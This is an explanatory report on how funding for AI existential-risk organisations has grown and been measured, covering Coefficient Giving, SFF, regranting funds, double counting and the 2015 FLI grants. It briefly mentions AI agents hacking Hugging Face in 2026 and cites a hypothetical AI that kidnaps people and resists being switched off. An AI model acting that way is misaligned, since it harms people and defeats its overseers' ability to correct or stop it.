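# How funding for AI existential-risk organisations has changed over time

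## Who pays for AI existential-risk work and how funding is measured

AI existential risk is the risk that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. People who worry about it expect AI systems to outperform humans at most tasks, and doubt that developers will know how to keep such systems working towards the goals humans intend. Researchers disagree sharply about how likely this outcome is. Most organisations that try to prevent it have nothing to sell and rely on donations and grants, so what they can do in a given year depends heavily on a fairly small number of wealthy people who are worried about the risk.

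The income of AI existential-risk organisations is part of AI safety funding, meaning money for work to reduce severe risks from advanced AI. Funders define this category differently. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running survey of the field by the grantmaking platform Manifund, reports that the OpenAI Foundation's "AI resilience" programme covers the safety of AI models, biological defences, cyber defences and AI's effects on young people. The foundation is a nonprofit with a large stake in the company OpenAI. It is debatable whether all of this work should count towards a funding total, and a total is of little use unless it comes with a definition of what it includes.

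### The organisations and their funders

Research institutes look for technical ways to make AI systems safe and spend mostly on salaries and computing power. Some evaluators, such as Apollo Research, test AI systems for dangerous abilities, while others, such as Epoch AI, track what the systems can do. Policy groups such as the Institute for Law & AI work on regulation. Training programmes such as BlueDot Impact bring new people into the field, and public campaigns try to change what voters and politicians think. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) campaigns and also makes grants. These categories overlap because some organisations do several kinds of work. For example, FAR.AI is a research institute, but its announcement *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) also lists workshops, fellowships, a coworking space in Berkeley and a planned governance team.

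Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is by far the largest funder. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, through their foundation Good Ventures. It also directed over $200 million from other donors in 2025 across all its causes, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises grants mainly for Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. General-purpose foundations provide a small share. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* page, for instance, lists two grants totalling $450,000 for international dialogues between scientists on AI risk.

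Regranting funds collect money from donors of all sizes and distribute it in smaller grants. Manifund lets individual "regrantors" make grants on their own judgement, and BlueDot makes grants of between $100 and $200,000. The argument for regranting is that it is faster and reaches projects that large foundations overlook. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) gives the example of Timaeus, a research group that started on $143,000 from four regrantors in August 2023 and eventually merged with Resolution, the recipient of Coefficient's largest AI safety grant. The example comes from a fundraising appeal, which is unlikely to highlight failed grants.

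Individual donors range from people who give $50 to a year-end fundraiser to Jan Beckers, a German technology investor who in September 2026 promised €50 million over three to seven years. Companies also give, though not always in cash. NVIDIA's pledge of October 2026 consists of computing power that NVIDIA values at $250 million over five years. Governments fund research directly and through pooled funds. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, a fund of over £27 million, combines public money with contributions from foundations and AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Astralis, another pooled fund, has more than a dozen donors but refuses money from major AI companies and their employees.

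### How a dollar travels

Charitable donations can take years to reach an organisation because many rich Americans first pay into a donor-advised fund. The IRS, the US tax authority, defines this as an account at a sponsoring charity, which takes legal control of the money while the donor keeps the right to advise on its use. The National Center for Family Philanthropy's *What are donor-advised funds?* explains that the payment is irrevocable and brings an immediate tax deduction. In an IRS example, a donor pays in $1,000,000, deducts the whole sum that year, and recommends payments to charities in later years. A stock-market boom can therefore raise charitable giving in one year and the income of AI safety organisations several years later.

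Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* describes how its grants are approved and paid. A staff member investigates a possible grant, usually for one to three months, and senior colleagues then approve it conditionally. Coefficient next recommends the grant to a body that holds the money, such as the Good Ventures Foundation or a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, and that body makes its own legal checks before paying. In 2024 the median wait between approval and payment was 22 days for a US nonprofit and 76 days for a university abroad. More than 99.5% of conditionally approved grants have been paid.

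So a commitment (money promised) from Coefficient is nearly as good as a disbursement (money paid out), but this is not true of every funder. The OpenAI Foundation had announced $815 million across all its programmes by late September 2026 and had paid out nearly $200 million, according to press reporting that Manifund cites. The Navigation Fund, the foundation of the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, and Manifund's impression is that the money was never paid out. SFF's totals are recommendations, and they also change. The fund cut the published figure for its 2026 main round by about $1.4 million within two weeks and publicly withdrew one grant.

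A grant's conditions matter as much as its size. A restricted grant pays for a particular project. Under Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)*, the recipient of a restricted grant must return any money it has not spent or contracted to spend by the end date, unless it gets an extension. General support lets the organisation choose how to spend the money. Two organisations with the same income can therefore differ a lot in how well they could survive a change of plan.

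A matching grant pays out only to the extent that other donors give. Tallinn offered a $10 million matching grant to the first round of Lightcone Commons, a joint grantmaking platform launched in July 2026, on condition that other funders put in $10 million. Matching makes a surge in income harder to interpret. If the public gives $1 million to a campaign and a donor matches it, income rises by $2 million, but the donor might have given their $1 million anyway.

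Runway is how long an organisation can operate on its reserves if no more money arrives. An organisation with $3 million in reserves and costs of $250,000 a month has a year of runway. A drop in donations that inconveniences a group with three years of runway may close one with three months. Outsiders rarely know how much runway a group has. *We're building grantmaking.ai*, which describes a public database of funding opportunities, says that nobody outside a project can tell whether it is fully funded or needs $30,000 to last another quarter.

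### Counting the same money twice

Suppose a foundation announces two grants in Year 1. It promises $3 million to a research institute, in three yearly instalments of $1 million, and gives $1 million to a regranting fund. The fund passes the whole $1 million on to small projects within the year and announces those grants too. An analyst who adds up every announcement gets $5 million for Year 1, but the institute and the projects together received $2 million.

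| | Sum of announced grants | Cash that reached the institute and the projects |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | $5M | $2M |
| Year 2 | $0 | $1M |
| Year 3 | $0 | $1M |
| All three years | $5M | $4M |

The tally is $1 million too high over the whole period because it counts the regranted $1 million twice. The error in timing is worse, because the announced figures show funding rising sharply and then disappearing, while the cash halved once and then held steady.

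Real grants have both features. Coefficient made BlueDot a three-year grant of $25.6 million in 2025, and BlueDot has since become a grantmaker itself, giving $9.15 million by November 2026. Some of that money may have come from Coefficient's grant. The Long-Term Future Fund, an older regranting fund that closed in August 2026, put around $2 million of its remaining money into Lightcone Commons, so a donation to the Long-Term Future Fund could appear in two grantmakers' records before any researcher received it. Manifund judges that such overlaps "shouldn't substantially change the big-picture numbers". That seems fair for the field total, because one funder is so large, but less so for studies of the smaller funds.

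Multi-year grants distort even the overall funding trend. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) announces $68 million for Epoch AI over three years and more than $70 million for the research lab Redwood Research over two. An analyst can spread such a grant over its term if the funder states it. Packard's records give the term of every grant, but many lists give only a date and an amount.

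### Measuring a surge

A funding spike is a rise in income well above the level of the preceding years, followed by a full or partial fall. The simplest measure of its size is the peak year's income divided by the earlier level. An organisation that goes from $1 million a year to $4 million has a ratio of 4.

How much of the rise lasts is a separate matter. The retained share answers it:

retained share = (later income − earlier level) ÷ (peak − earlier level)

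If the same organisation takes in $1.6 million two years after the peak, its retained share at two years is (1.6 − 1) ÷ (4 − 1) = 0.2, meaning that it has kept a fifth of the rise. A value of 0 means that income is back at its earlier level, and 1 means that it still equals the peak. The value is negative if income falls below the earlier level, and it is above 1 if income exceeds the peak.

The result depends on the choice of earlier level, which is often a judgement call when income was already uneven. With an earlier level of $1.3 million, the retained share drops to 0.11. The formula also doesn't account for growth that was already under way. An organisation whose income was growing by 17% a year would go from $1 million to $1.6 million in three years without any spike, so a retained share of 0.2 is weak evidence that a burst of publicity had a lasting benefit.

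Donor retention is the share of one year's donors who give to the same organisation again the next year. If 500 people give and 200 of them return, retention is 40%. This measure counts donors, while the retained share counts money, so one can be low when the other is high. For example, a group can lose most of its new small donors but keep all of its extra income because one wealthy supporter doubled a gift.

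### Three causes that look alike

An annual total doesn't show why income rose. Public attention after a news event, a book or a famous person's warning may have brought in first-time donors. Existing donors may have become richer, for instance because their shares or cryptocurrency rose in price, or one large funder may have changed its mind.

Records of individual gifts can help show whether funding rose because of attention, new wealth or a funder's decision. Attention brings many new donors, who mostly give small amounts. New wealth brings bigger gifts from familiar donors, often in assets other than cash. A funder's decision appears as a single line in one organisation's accounts, but it may raise the income of dozens of organisations in the same year. After a burst of attention, later income depends on whether the new donors keep giving. After a rise in wealth, it depends on asset prices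 and the donors' continued interest, and after a funder's decision, on how long the grants last and whether the funder renews them.

Coefficient Giving explained its 2026 expansion in a September post. Its head of AI and biosecurity grantmaking had come to expect transformative AI sooner, and wanted organisations to start growing before an expected wave of new philanthropic money arrived. The funder also changed its procedures so that a typical grant needs active sign-off from only one person besides the investigator. It approved one initial $10 million grant 12 days after the first conversation.

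However, the causes are linked. The post lists rapid progress in AI capabilities and the revenue growth of AI companies among the things that shortened the timelines. Both also make headlines, and the revenue growth makes some potential donors rich. Rapid progress in AI can therefore set off all three kinds of spike at about the same time, and an analyst who attributes the whole rise to public concern will overestimate its effect.

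### What the records leave out

Grant databases are the most convenient source but also the easiest to misread. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, Coefficient usually adds a grant to its database within a few months of making it but sometimes waits for the recipient to announce it, so totals for recent months are too low. It also groups some similar grants together and, in rare cases, withholds one for safety or privacy. Figures for its AI safety giving in 2025 vary by source: $324 million in its main AI fund's database, $351 million in its September 2026 post, and $409 million in Manifund's count, which includes a second fund. Manifund also found that about 123 older grants, worth $4.9 million, were missing from the Long-Term Future Fund's public database.

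Manifund's database, Trace, tries to fill such gaps by combining funders' lists with tax returns, recipients' disclosures and estimates. Manifund warns on its sources page that AI does most of the sorting by cause and may make mistakes, and that the estimates are best guesses. The launch post, *Announcing Trace* (August 2026), gave a total of $2.8 billion in AI safety funding since 2003. By November the total was $3.5 billion. Some of the difference may come from new grants and some from old grants newly entered, so the increase is not a reliable measure of the field's growth.

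US charity tax returns cover money from every source, including donors who publish nothing about their giving. The annual return, Form 990, gives total contributions, and its Schedule B lists large contributors. The public copy usually shows the amounts they gave but not their names, though private foundations must disclose the names too, under the rules in the IRS's *Public disclosure and availability of exempt organizations returns and applications*. Without the names, readers can often distinguish one gift of $3 million from a hundred gifts of $30,000, but they can't tell who gave or whether the same donors gave again.

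US charities' tax returns do not list small donors individually. The IRS's *Instructions for Schedule B (Form 990)* (2024) set the basic threshold for listing a donor at $5,000 a year, but a charity with broad public support need list only donors who gave more than 2% of its contributions if that amount is higher. In the IRS's example, a charity that received $700,000 can leave out a donor who gave $11,000. A charity that uses accrual accounting may also count a pledge of property as a contribution before the property arrives. Each return covers a completed tax year, so returns do not yet cover the events of 2026, and groups outside the United States generally do not file them.

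Organisations' own fundraising reports appear sooner and give more detail, but each organisation chooses what to include and when to publish. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* is typical. It gives a total for "funding commitments" in 2025 and names the principal funders, but it omits the size and length of each grant, so readers cannot calculate FAR.AI's income for that year from it. The best reports include the number of donors and how many of them had given before, which no other record shows. Outsiders cannot calculate an organisation's donor retention without those counts. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation founded in 2000, has the longest published series of small-donor fundraisers in the field.

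## Yearly totals since 2014 and the foundation behind most of them

Annual AI safety funding has grown from roughly $9 million in 2017 to about half a billion dollars in 2025, and funders' plans for 2026 total well over $1 billion. These figures come from several people who counted different things, so some of the apparent growth comes from changes in definition.

The earliest estimates come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to find the best ways of helping others. The Centre for Effective Altruism estimated the field's spending in 2017, the careers charity 80,000 Hours estimated the movement's own spending in 2019, and the philosopher Toby Ord gave a range for 2020 in his book *The Precipice*. The figures for 2023 and 2024 are based on an outsider's tally of the main funders' grants, last updated in January 2025. Those for 2025 and 2026 are sums of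 the estimates in Manifund's August 2026 bulletin, which covers Coefficient Giving and ten other funders. Two further rows substitute Coefficient's own published totals.

| Year | Total | Coefficient's part | What the total counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–2016 | $10M in one gift | none | Elon Musk's 2015 donation to FLI; not a field total |
| 2017 | $9M | not separated | Centre for Effective Altruism's estimate of spending |
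| 2019 | $40M | not separated | 80,000 Hours' estimate, based on Coefficient's grant database |
| 2020 | $10M–$50M | not separated | Ord's range for spending on AI risk |
| 2022 | $32M from one funder | none | FTX Future Fund grants, February to August; not a field total |
| 2023 | $80M | $46M (57%) | Grants by Coefficient, SFF and the Long-Term Future Fund |
| 2024 | $111M | $64M (57%) | Grants by eight named funders, plus $1M for others |
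| 2024, adjusted | $216M | $168M (78%) | The same, with Coefficient's own figure |
| 2025 | about $550M | $400M (73%) | Manifund's figures for eleven funders |
| 2025, adjusted | about $500M | $351M (70%) | The same, with Coefficient's own figure |
| 2026, expected | about $1.8B | $1B (56%) | Manifund's projections for the same funders |

The early figures are accurate to within an order of magnitude at best. In 2017 Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation gave $30 million to OpenAI's nonprofit, according to Forbes India's *Change agents*, which is more than three times the estimate of what the entire field spent that year. Both numbers can be right, because an estimate of one year's spending leaves out most of a large grant that the recipient has not yet used, and whether OpenAI's budget belongs in the field is a matter of judgement. The 2019 estimate relies on one funder's database, so it is little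 guide to other funders.

The table has no row for 2021. That year FLI received a gift of cryptocurrency nominally worth $665 million, more than any total in the table before 2026, and including it completely changes the picture of the field.

Definitions also explain why two totals for 2024 differ so much. Before the year's grants were known, a commenter on the tally projected $189 million, but the tally came to $111.2 million. The projection included $30 million for AI companies' own safety work, $20 million for a British government taskforce and $30 million for FLI, though the commenter doubted the FLI figure. The tally leaves out the companies' own work and the taskforce, and has $5 million for FLI. These three differences account for $75 million of the $78 million gap. The commenter's estimate for Coefficient was higher than the tally's, but Coefficient's share of the projection was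 only 42%, because the broader definition includes money from companies and governments.

### Did funding really quintuple in 2025?

The unadjusted totals rose fivefold in a single year, from $111 million to about $550 million. On a like-for-like basis, the increase was roughly half as large.

Coefficient is the main reason. The 2024 tally includes $63.6 million in Coefficient grants for research on severe risks from advanced AI, taken from its database in January 2025, when Coefficient had probably not yet published some of its late-2024 grants. For 2025, Manifund instead counted every public grant from two Coefficient funds, one for AI and one for opportunities across global catastrophic risks (dangers that could kill a large part of humanity, such as engineered pandemics). Those grants came to about $400 million. Because the two figures cover different sets of grants, the more than sixfold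 difference between them doesn't show how much Coefficient's giving rose.

Coefficient Giving reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and setting up organisations). Both figures use the same definition, so its giving in these areas roughly doubled. Within these totals, grants by its technical research team rose faster, from a reported $46 million to $157 million. The totals may not cover all of Coefficient's AI work, because its description of the portfolio does not mention policy work, which it also funds.

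Outside donors complicate the check further because Coefficient's database generally omits grants that it recommends to donors other than Good Ventures. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger (2025), writes that those donors accounted for about 15% of the money Coefficient raised or directed in 2024, and he calls the database an "increasingly inaccurate picture" of the organisation's work. A count based on it will tend to miss more as Coefficient takes on more donors.

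Four funders have comparable figures for 2024 and 2025. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, directed over $60 million in 2025, more than twice its 2024 total.

| Funder | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient (own figures) | $168M | $351M |
| Longview Philanthropy | about $30M | $60M |
| SFF (AI grants only) | $13M | $29M |
| Manifund | $1.5M | $6M |
| Total | about $213M | about $446M |

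Combined funding rose by a factor of 2.1 in one year, and double counting is too small to change the result much. This is still very fast growth for a charitable field, though much less than a fivefold rise.

The 2026 row is the least reliable of the recent ones. Manifund calculated Longview's $350 million by doubling what Longview appeared to have moved in the first half of the year. It based its $250 million estimate for the OpenAI Foundation on $130 million of announced grants and a plan to give $1 billion across all causes. The $100 million for Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit that funds work on AI misuse and on cooperation between AI systems, comes from a job advertisement. If Longview and the OpenAI Foundation each gave half of what Manifund expects, Coefficient's share of the total would be about 67% instead of 56%. The apparent decline in its share therefore depends on money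 that Longview and the OpenAI Foundation may not give.

Coefficient Giving's own forecasts have been unreliable too. In March 2026 it warned that its AI giving might not "increase dramatically" that year, because its staff might spend their time setting up organisations that would receive money later. By September it was on track to commit more than $1 billion, about three times the 2025 figure.

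### How Coefficient came to fund AI safety

Coefficient grew out of a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded GiveWell, a charity evaluator, in 2007, and Tuna and Moskovitz started Good Ventures in 2011. Coefficient was called GiveWell Labs, then Open Philanthropy. The Next Web reports that Coefficient's founders and early staff were sympathetic to effective altruism, and credits this with putting it years ahead of others on AI safety.

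Coefficient looks for causes that affect many people a lot (importance), get little attention relative to their importance (neglectedness), and offer ways to make progress that a funder can see (tractability). AI risk was clearly neglected when Coefficient began working on it in 2015, since hardly any other philanthropists were interested. Its importance depended on a forecast. In a 2016 passage that Berger quotes, Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. He expected the consequences to be mostly good, but thought that misuse or a major accident could be catastrophic for the whole world. Tractability was the weak point, because there were few researchers to fund and little agreement about what they should do.

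The donors' first gifts were tentative by later standards. According to Forbes India, the couple gave $1 million to FLI about a decade ago, before the $30 million for OpenAI. Moskovitz also invested in the AI company Anthropic in 2021. At the time, OpenAI and Anthropic both presented themselves as unusually committed to safety, so backing them could look like safety work. Neither the couple nor their foundation holds a stake in OpenAI. In early 2025 the couple moved the Anthropic stake, worth an estimated $500 million that November, into a nonprofit vehicle, partly to dispel any appearance of a conflict of interest.

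Berger had joined the organisation to research global public health and was "a bit skeptical" of its AI work, according to Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. In his letter about 2025, Berger writes that he began each of the last few years half expecting AI progress to slow down, and that it never did. Such views affect the totals because Coefficient weighs AI against malaria, farm animal welfare and its other causes. Its rule has been that the last dollar spent on each cause should do about as much good as the last dollar spent on any other. If its leaders come to think that AI is more urgent, or that good AI projects are easier to find, then under this rule they should move money to AI, whether or not the public has noticed a change.

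The proportions are only weak evidence of such a shift. By the tally's count, about $336 million of Coefficient's $2.8 billion in grants up to about 2023 went to AI safety, or 12%. In 2025, AI received about a third of just over $1 billion, by Coefficient's own definition. But Coefficient's figure for 2024 is about 2.6 times the tally's, so the change of definition could account for most of the apparent rise. Coefficient's description of its decisions is better evidence. In its review of 2023, Coefficient Giving (2024) says a "chaotic macro environment" over the previous couple of years led it to revise its priorities and expand its work on global catastrophic risks.

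### A few very large grants

Coefficient's yearly totals vary widely because a few large grants can determine them. In the tally, its median AI safety grant is about $257,000, but its average is $1.67 million, more than six times as much. SFF's average is less than three times its median ($274,000 against $100,000).

Multi-year grants make the yearly totals even more uneven. For example, the tally records all of a five-year, $11 million grant to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, under 2021. Counting grants this way may be one reason Coefficient's figure for 2023 is low.

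The effect was much larger in 2026. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. It made most of its grants over $20 million for global catastrophic risks in 2026. Its $160 million for Resolution, an alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, is more than the tally's total for all funders in 2024.

Together with the grants to Epoch AI and Redwood Research, that makes about $298 million for three organisations, or close to 30% of the $1 billion expected for the year. The Epoch and Redwood grants add $138 million to the 2026 total, but they run for three and two years respectively. Spread evenly over those terms, they come to about $58 million a year, so about $80 million of the money counted in 2026 is for later years.

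### What limited its spending

Money has rarely been the main constraint. Forbes India put Moskovitz's personal fortune at $11 billion in late 2025, with roughly another $10 billion already in Good Ventures and more in donor-advised funds. The couple want to give nearly all of it away as quickly as they can, but have found this hard because the fortune keeps growing. If they spent $1 billion a year on AI and nothing on other causes, the combined $21 billion would last two decades even without investment returns.

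In the early years Coefficient Giving lacked people to fund and a clear idea of what they should work on, so it paid for training and for small research centres with a lot of freedom. Its example is MATS, a research mentorship programme that began as a student side project. Coefficient first funded MATS in 2019, with a grant of $250,000, and the first cohort had five fellows. MATS now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people each, and says that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Coefficient chose this success story itself, and some of those alumni would surely have entered the field anyway. The example still shows why a small early grant can matter more to later funding than its size suggests, because a funder needs enough researchers to fund before it can give $157 million.

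By early 2025, Coefficient's technical team thought that better AI models had made practical safety experiments easier. It believed the main constraints were now funding and trained people, not a shortage of useful research directions. It published a detailed request for proposals, simplified the approval process for it, and more than tripled its giving, making over 200 grants. This growth didn't require a surge in public concern, because the money was already available and the staff had become more willing and able to spend it.

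Grantmakers are now in short supply. Coefficient's staff argue in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that nobody has sent in good applications to fill some important gaps. To fill them, someone at Coefficient has to work out what is missing, find a founder and help start the organisation, which takes far more staff time per dollar than assessing proposals. Coefficient closed its technical request for proposals to focus on this work, although it would have preferred to have enough staff for both. Hiring is hard because suitable candidates can often earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at an AI company.

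Staff who are recruiting have an obvious reason to say their field needs more people like them, but the numbers are consistent with the complaint. Manifund counts 70 full-time staff on AI safety at Coefficient and about 39 at the ten other funders combined. A billion dollars works out at around $14 million for each of Coefficient's 70.

A funder with plenty of money and little time will prefer one $20 million grant to a hundred grants of $200,000, which puts small organisations at a disadvantage. Coefficient Giving expects to "keep saying no to many proposals, even good ones". A rejected organisation may therefore be ineffective, just small, or outside the current strategy. Coefficient's staff have publicly warned outsiders not to read anything into a refusal, since they turn down the vast majority of what they see for many different reasons.

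### The withdrawal of 2024

Sometimes the reason is a decision by the donors. In 2024 Good Ventures decided to stop funding several of the smaller areas in which Coefficient had been making grants. Coefficient could still recommend grants in those areas, but would have to find another funder.

Lightcone Infrastructure was among the organisations affected. It runs LessWrong, an online forum where much of the early discussion of AI risk took place, and Lighthaven, a conference venue in Berkeley. At the end of November 2024 it appealed to the public for $3 million to cover the following year. Overall AI safety funding was rising at the time, but Lightcone's largest funder had changed its mind about supporting it.

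Within about two years of the break, Moskovitz's money was again going through a Lightcone project. He is one of the initial funders of Lightcone Commons, which Lightcone's head, Oliver Habryka, announced in 2026. The platform passes the money on to other organisations.

Good Ventures' influence over what Coefficient can fund is weakening a little as other donors join. Those other donors supplied about 15% of the money in 2024 and, based on the figures in Berger's letter, a little under a fifth in 2025. But Berger points out that they have their own preferences and that Coefficient can't treat their money as interchangeable. For example, money from a donor who joined to fight lead poisoning wouldn't be available for an AI forum.

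### SFF and the growing queue

The second-largest funder in the 2023 and 2024 tallies was Tallinn's fund, SFF, which began making grants in 2019. It distributes money in rounds through the S-process, in which a panel of "recommenders" reads the applications. Each recommender enters a curve for each applicant, showing how valuable the first dollars would be and how quickly that value falls as the applicant receives more. Software gives each recommender a share of the budget and spends it in small steps, each time funding the applicant for whom that recommender values the next dollar most.

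Suppose a recommender has $500,000 to allocate and values each of the first $200,000 to Group A at 10, each further dollar to A at 2, and every dollar to Group B at 5. The software sends $200,000 to A and $300,000 to B. If another recommender has already given A $200,000, the whole $500,000 goes to B. The panel doesn't have to agree, so one enthusiastic member can be enough to get an unusual project funded. At Coefficient, such a project needs an approach that fits the organisation's strategy and an investigator with time for it.

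SFF's AI grants came to about $30 million in 2023 and $13.2 million in 2024, when its grants to all causes totalled $19.9 million. In 2025 it recommended about $34 million to 89 organisations. One analyst used the organisations' websites to sort them by cause and estimated that between $28.2 million and $30.6 million went to AI, depending on how to treat groups that do several kinds of work. For 2026 SFF planned to give between $20 million and $40 million. Its giving has fluctuated within a fairly narrow range, while Coefficient's has multiplied.

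The number of good applicants did not stay in that range. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) compares the three rounds in which he served as a recommender. He struggled to find worthy applications in 2021, found plenty in 2024, and found still more in 2025, many of them growing beyond what the fund could support. This is one person's judgement. He stresses that he had too little time to investigate most applications seriously, and his standards may have shifted over the four years. But Coefficient also describes a field that was short of fundable projects early on and had many more by 2025.

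Mowshowitz saw good organisations that lacked money, while Coefficient's staff see too few organisations to use the money available. They seem to disagree about what is scarce now because they are looking at different parts of the field. SFF's recommenders see established groups and small projects that apply for perhaps $100,000 or $1 million. Coefficient is trying to create organisations that can use tens of millions, and many of those have no founder yet. The field's total funding can therefore rise without helping a small group.

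That is also why Mowshowitz advises individual donors to back people whose work they know at first hand. He thinks large funders have probably already paid for the best opportunities that are easy to recognise. If he is right, individual donations are worth more than their share of the total suggests. That share is now tiny. $5 million raised from the public would have equalled more than half of the field's estimated spending in 2017, but only about 1% in 2025.

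### Is the money too concentrated?

Using consistent definitions, Coefficient's share was probably about 70% in both 2024 and 2025. The adjusted figure of 78% for 2024 is too high because that year's tally omits Longview. Adding about $30 million for Longview lowers the share to 68%.

Critics have made this concentration a political argument. The best known is Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher of technology culture who has documented hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation of advanced AI or a moratorium. She traces much of their money to a few donors connected with effective altruism: Moskovitz, Tallinn, the Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Fortune (2025) reported that by November 2025 she put the donors' combined contribution at more than $1 billion. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI,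 cited her research as evidence that public distrust of AI was manufactured.

In October 2026 Weiss-Blatt published a new total of $2.879 billion, about 71% of it from Coefficient. That share would be roughly $2.04 billion, which is close to the sum of other figures. The tally's $336 million up to about 2023, Coefficient's own $168 million and $351 million for the next two years, and the billion expected for 2026 add up to about $1.86 billion, and a broader definition for the years before 2024 would raise that sum. Her total is also close to the $2.8 billion that Manifund's database showed in August, although Manifund is part of the field she criticises. The size of the total is therefore not really in dispute, but a total of announced grants also includes money that recipients will only receive in 2027 or 2028.

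Nearly half of Coefficient's reported AI portfolio in 2025, $157 million of $351 million, came from its technical research team. The work that team funds, such as papers on how to monitor AI models, is unlikely to turn the public against AI. Grants for policy groups and campaigns are better evidence for Sacks's claim, but they show only that someone tried to influence opinion. A list of donors can't show that the attempt succeeded. For that, he would need evidence that people would worry less about AI without these groups.

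The donors reject the idea that safety work is opposed to AI. Tuna compared AI to nuclear power in Forbes India, saying that early accidents led the United States to regulate the nuclear industry almost out of existence, and that more thoughtful rules beforehand might have left more room for innovation. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen also call safety a form of progress and note that Coefficient funds work to speed up science and technology. This is a fair answer to the charge that Coefficient wants to stop technological progress, but it doesn't address the charge that one foundation has too much influence.

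The second charge is serious, and supporters of AI safety have as much reason to worry about it as opponents do. When AI agents hacked the developer platform Hugging Face in July 2026, Redwood Research was one of two key outside organisations that OpenAI brought in, according to Smith. Coefficient had helped Redwood get started and still finances it. Redwood may well have been the best choice, and nothing suggests that its funder interfered. But if one foundation pays for most of a field, many of the experts who could check each other's work have the same funder, and some will hesitate to criticise it. A group that loses this funder's support also has few other funders to approach, as Lightcone found in 2024.

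Other critics have used much less accurate numbers. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes a *New York Post* article about a Bull Moose Project report, which claims that a network of donors around Coefficient has spent $5.9 billion and publicly pledged another $37.8 billion. The article presents this as the cost of "AI doomerism". Pixel Envy calls it deceptive, and the figures support that charge. Tuna and Moskovitz had given away a little over $4 billion for all purposes by late 2025, and the largest share went to global health, including malaria prevention and clean water. It is hard to reach $5.9 billion without counting such grants. The article's own figure for donations to political candidates, "dark money" groups and AI safety organisations is $611 million, about a tenth of the $5.9 billion.

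## The first wave of public attention, 2014 to 2016

Until mid-2014, few people outside a small community of researchers, bloggers and donors had heard the argument that AI might threaten human survival. That summer Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), published *Superintelligence*. The book argues that AI systems may become far more intelligent than humans, and that it will be hard to give them goals that match what people want. Soares (2015), MIRI's executive director, gave the example of a system built to find a cure for cancer, which might kidnap people for experiments and resist being switched off because both would help it reach its goal.

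Famous people soon gave similar warnings. Android Authority's *$7 million in grants awarded to projects* (2015) quotes Elon Musk calling AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes" and Stephen Hawking warning that it could end the human race. Bill Gates, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Sam Altman spoke publicly about the dangers of AI in 2015.

In January 2015 FLI, which was less than a year old and had no paid staff, held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI. There, MIRI, FHI and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) met leading academic AI researchers and people from the AI company DeepMind. FLI then published an open letter calling for research on how to keep AI "robust and beneficial". *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) lists the founders of DeepMind and research leaders at Facebook,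 IBM and Microsoft among the signatories.

### Musk's $10 million

Musk attended the conference, according to CSER (2015), and within days of the letter he promised FLI $10 million for research. He gave the letter as his reason: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". He was already an adviser to CSER, and Fortune (2020) reports that Bostrom's views had influenced him, so the letter probably affected the timing and recipient of his donation more than his beliefs.

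FLI put about $6 million of the gift into a grant competition for research projects and for new centres working on policy and forecasting. Nearly 300 teams and individuals applied. After a first round of expert review, finalists submitted new proposals, and a panel that met in late June picked 37 projects to share about $7 million over up to three years. The average was about $190,000 per project, but the sizes varied a lot. FLI earmarked $1.5 million for a joint Oxford and Cambridge research centre, while AI Impacts, a small forecasting project, got $49,310. Grace (2015), in *New funding for AI Impacts*, expected that to pay for one part-time researcher for a year, with a little left over.

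The extra million came from Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, which added $1,186,000 after deciding that good proposals would otherwise go unfunded. Its staff reviewed applications with help from Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. The grant also solved a problem with the terms of Musk's money. FLI had to spend the $6 million at a rate of $2 million a year for three years. Most projects would start together, so a one-year project costing $100,000 would use money from the first year and leave $100,000 idle in each of the next two. Open Philanthropy's money could pay for short projects, and many applicants also agreed to spread their work over a longer period.

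Open Philanthropy was pleased with the result but thought that FLI had rushed parts of the process. FLI told finalists that proposals under $100,000 had a better chance, and some applicants wondered whether such small grants were worth applying for. Several strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between rounds. Open Philanthropy thought their absence might help explain why the winners included relatively little work on deep learning, the technique behind today's AI systems.

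### How long the money lasted

Most of the projects started by September 2015, so the longest ran until 2018. FLI then held a second competition. Conn (2018), in *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust*, lists ten grants and says the money came from Musk's original $10 million. The two competitions account for about $8 million of it.

FLI never recorded anything close to $10 million in any year of this period, according to its tax filings, which are collected in ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*.

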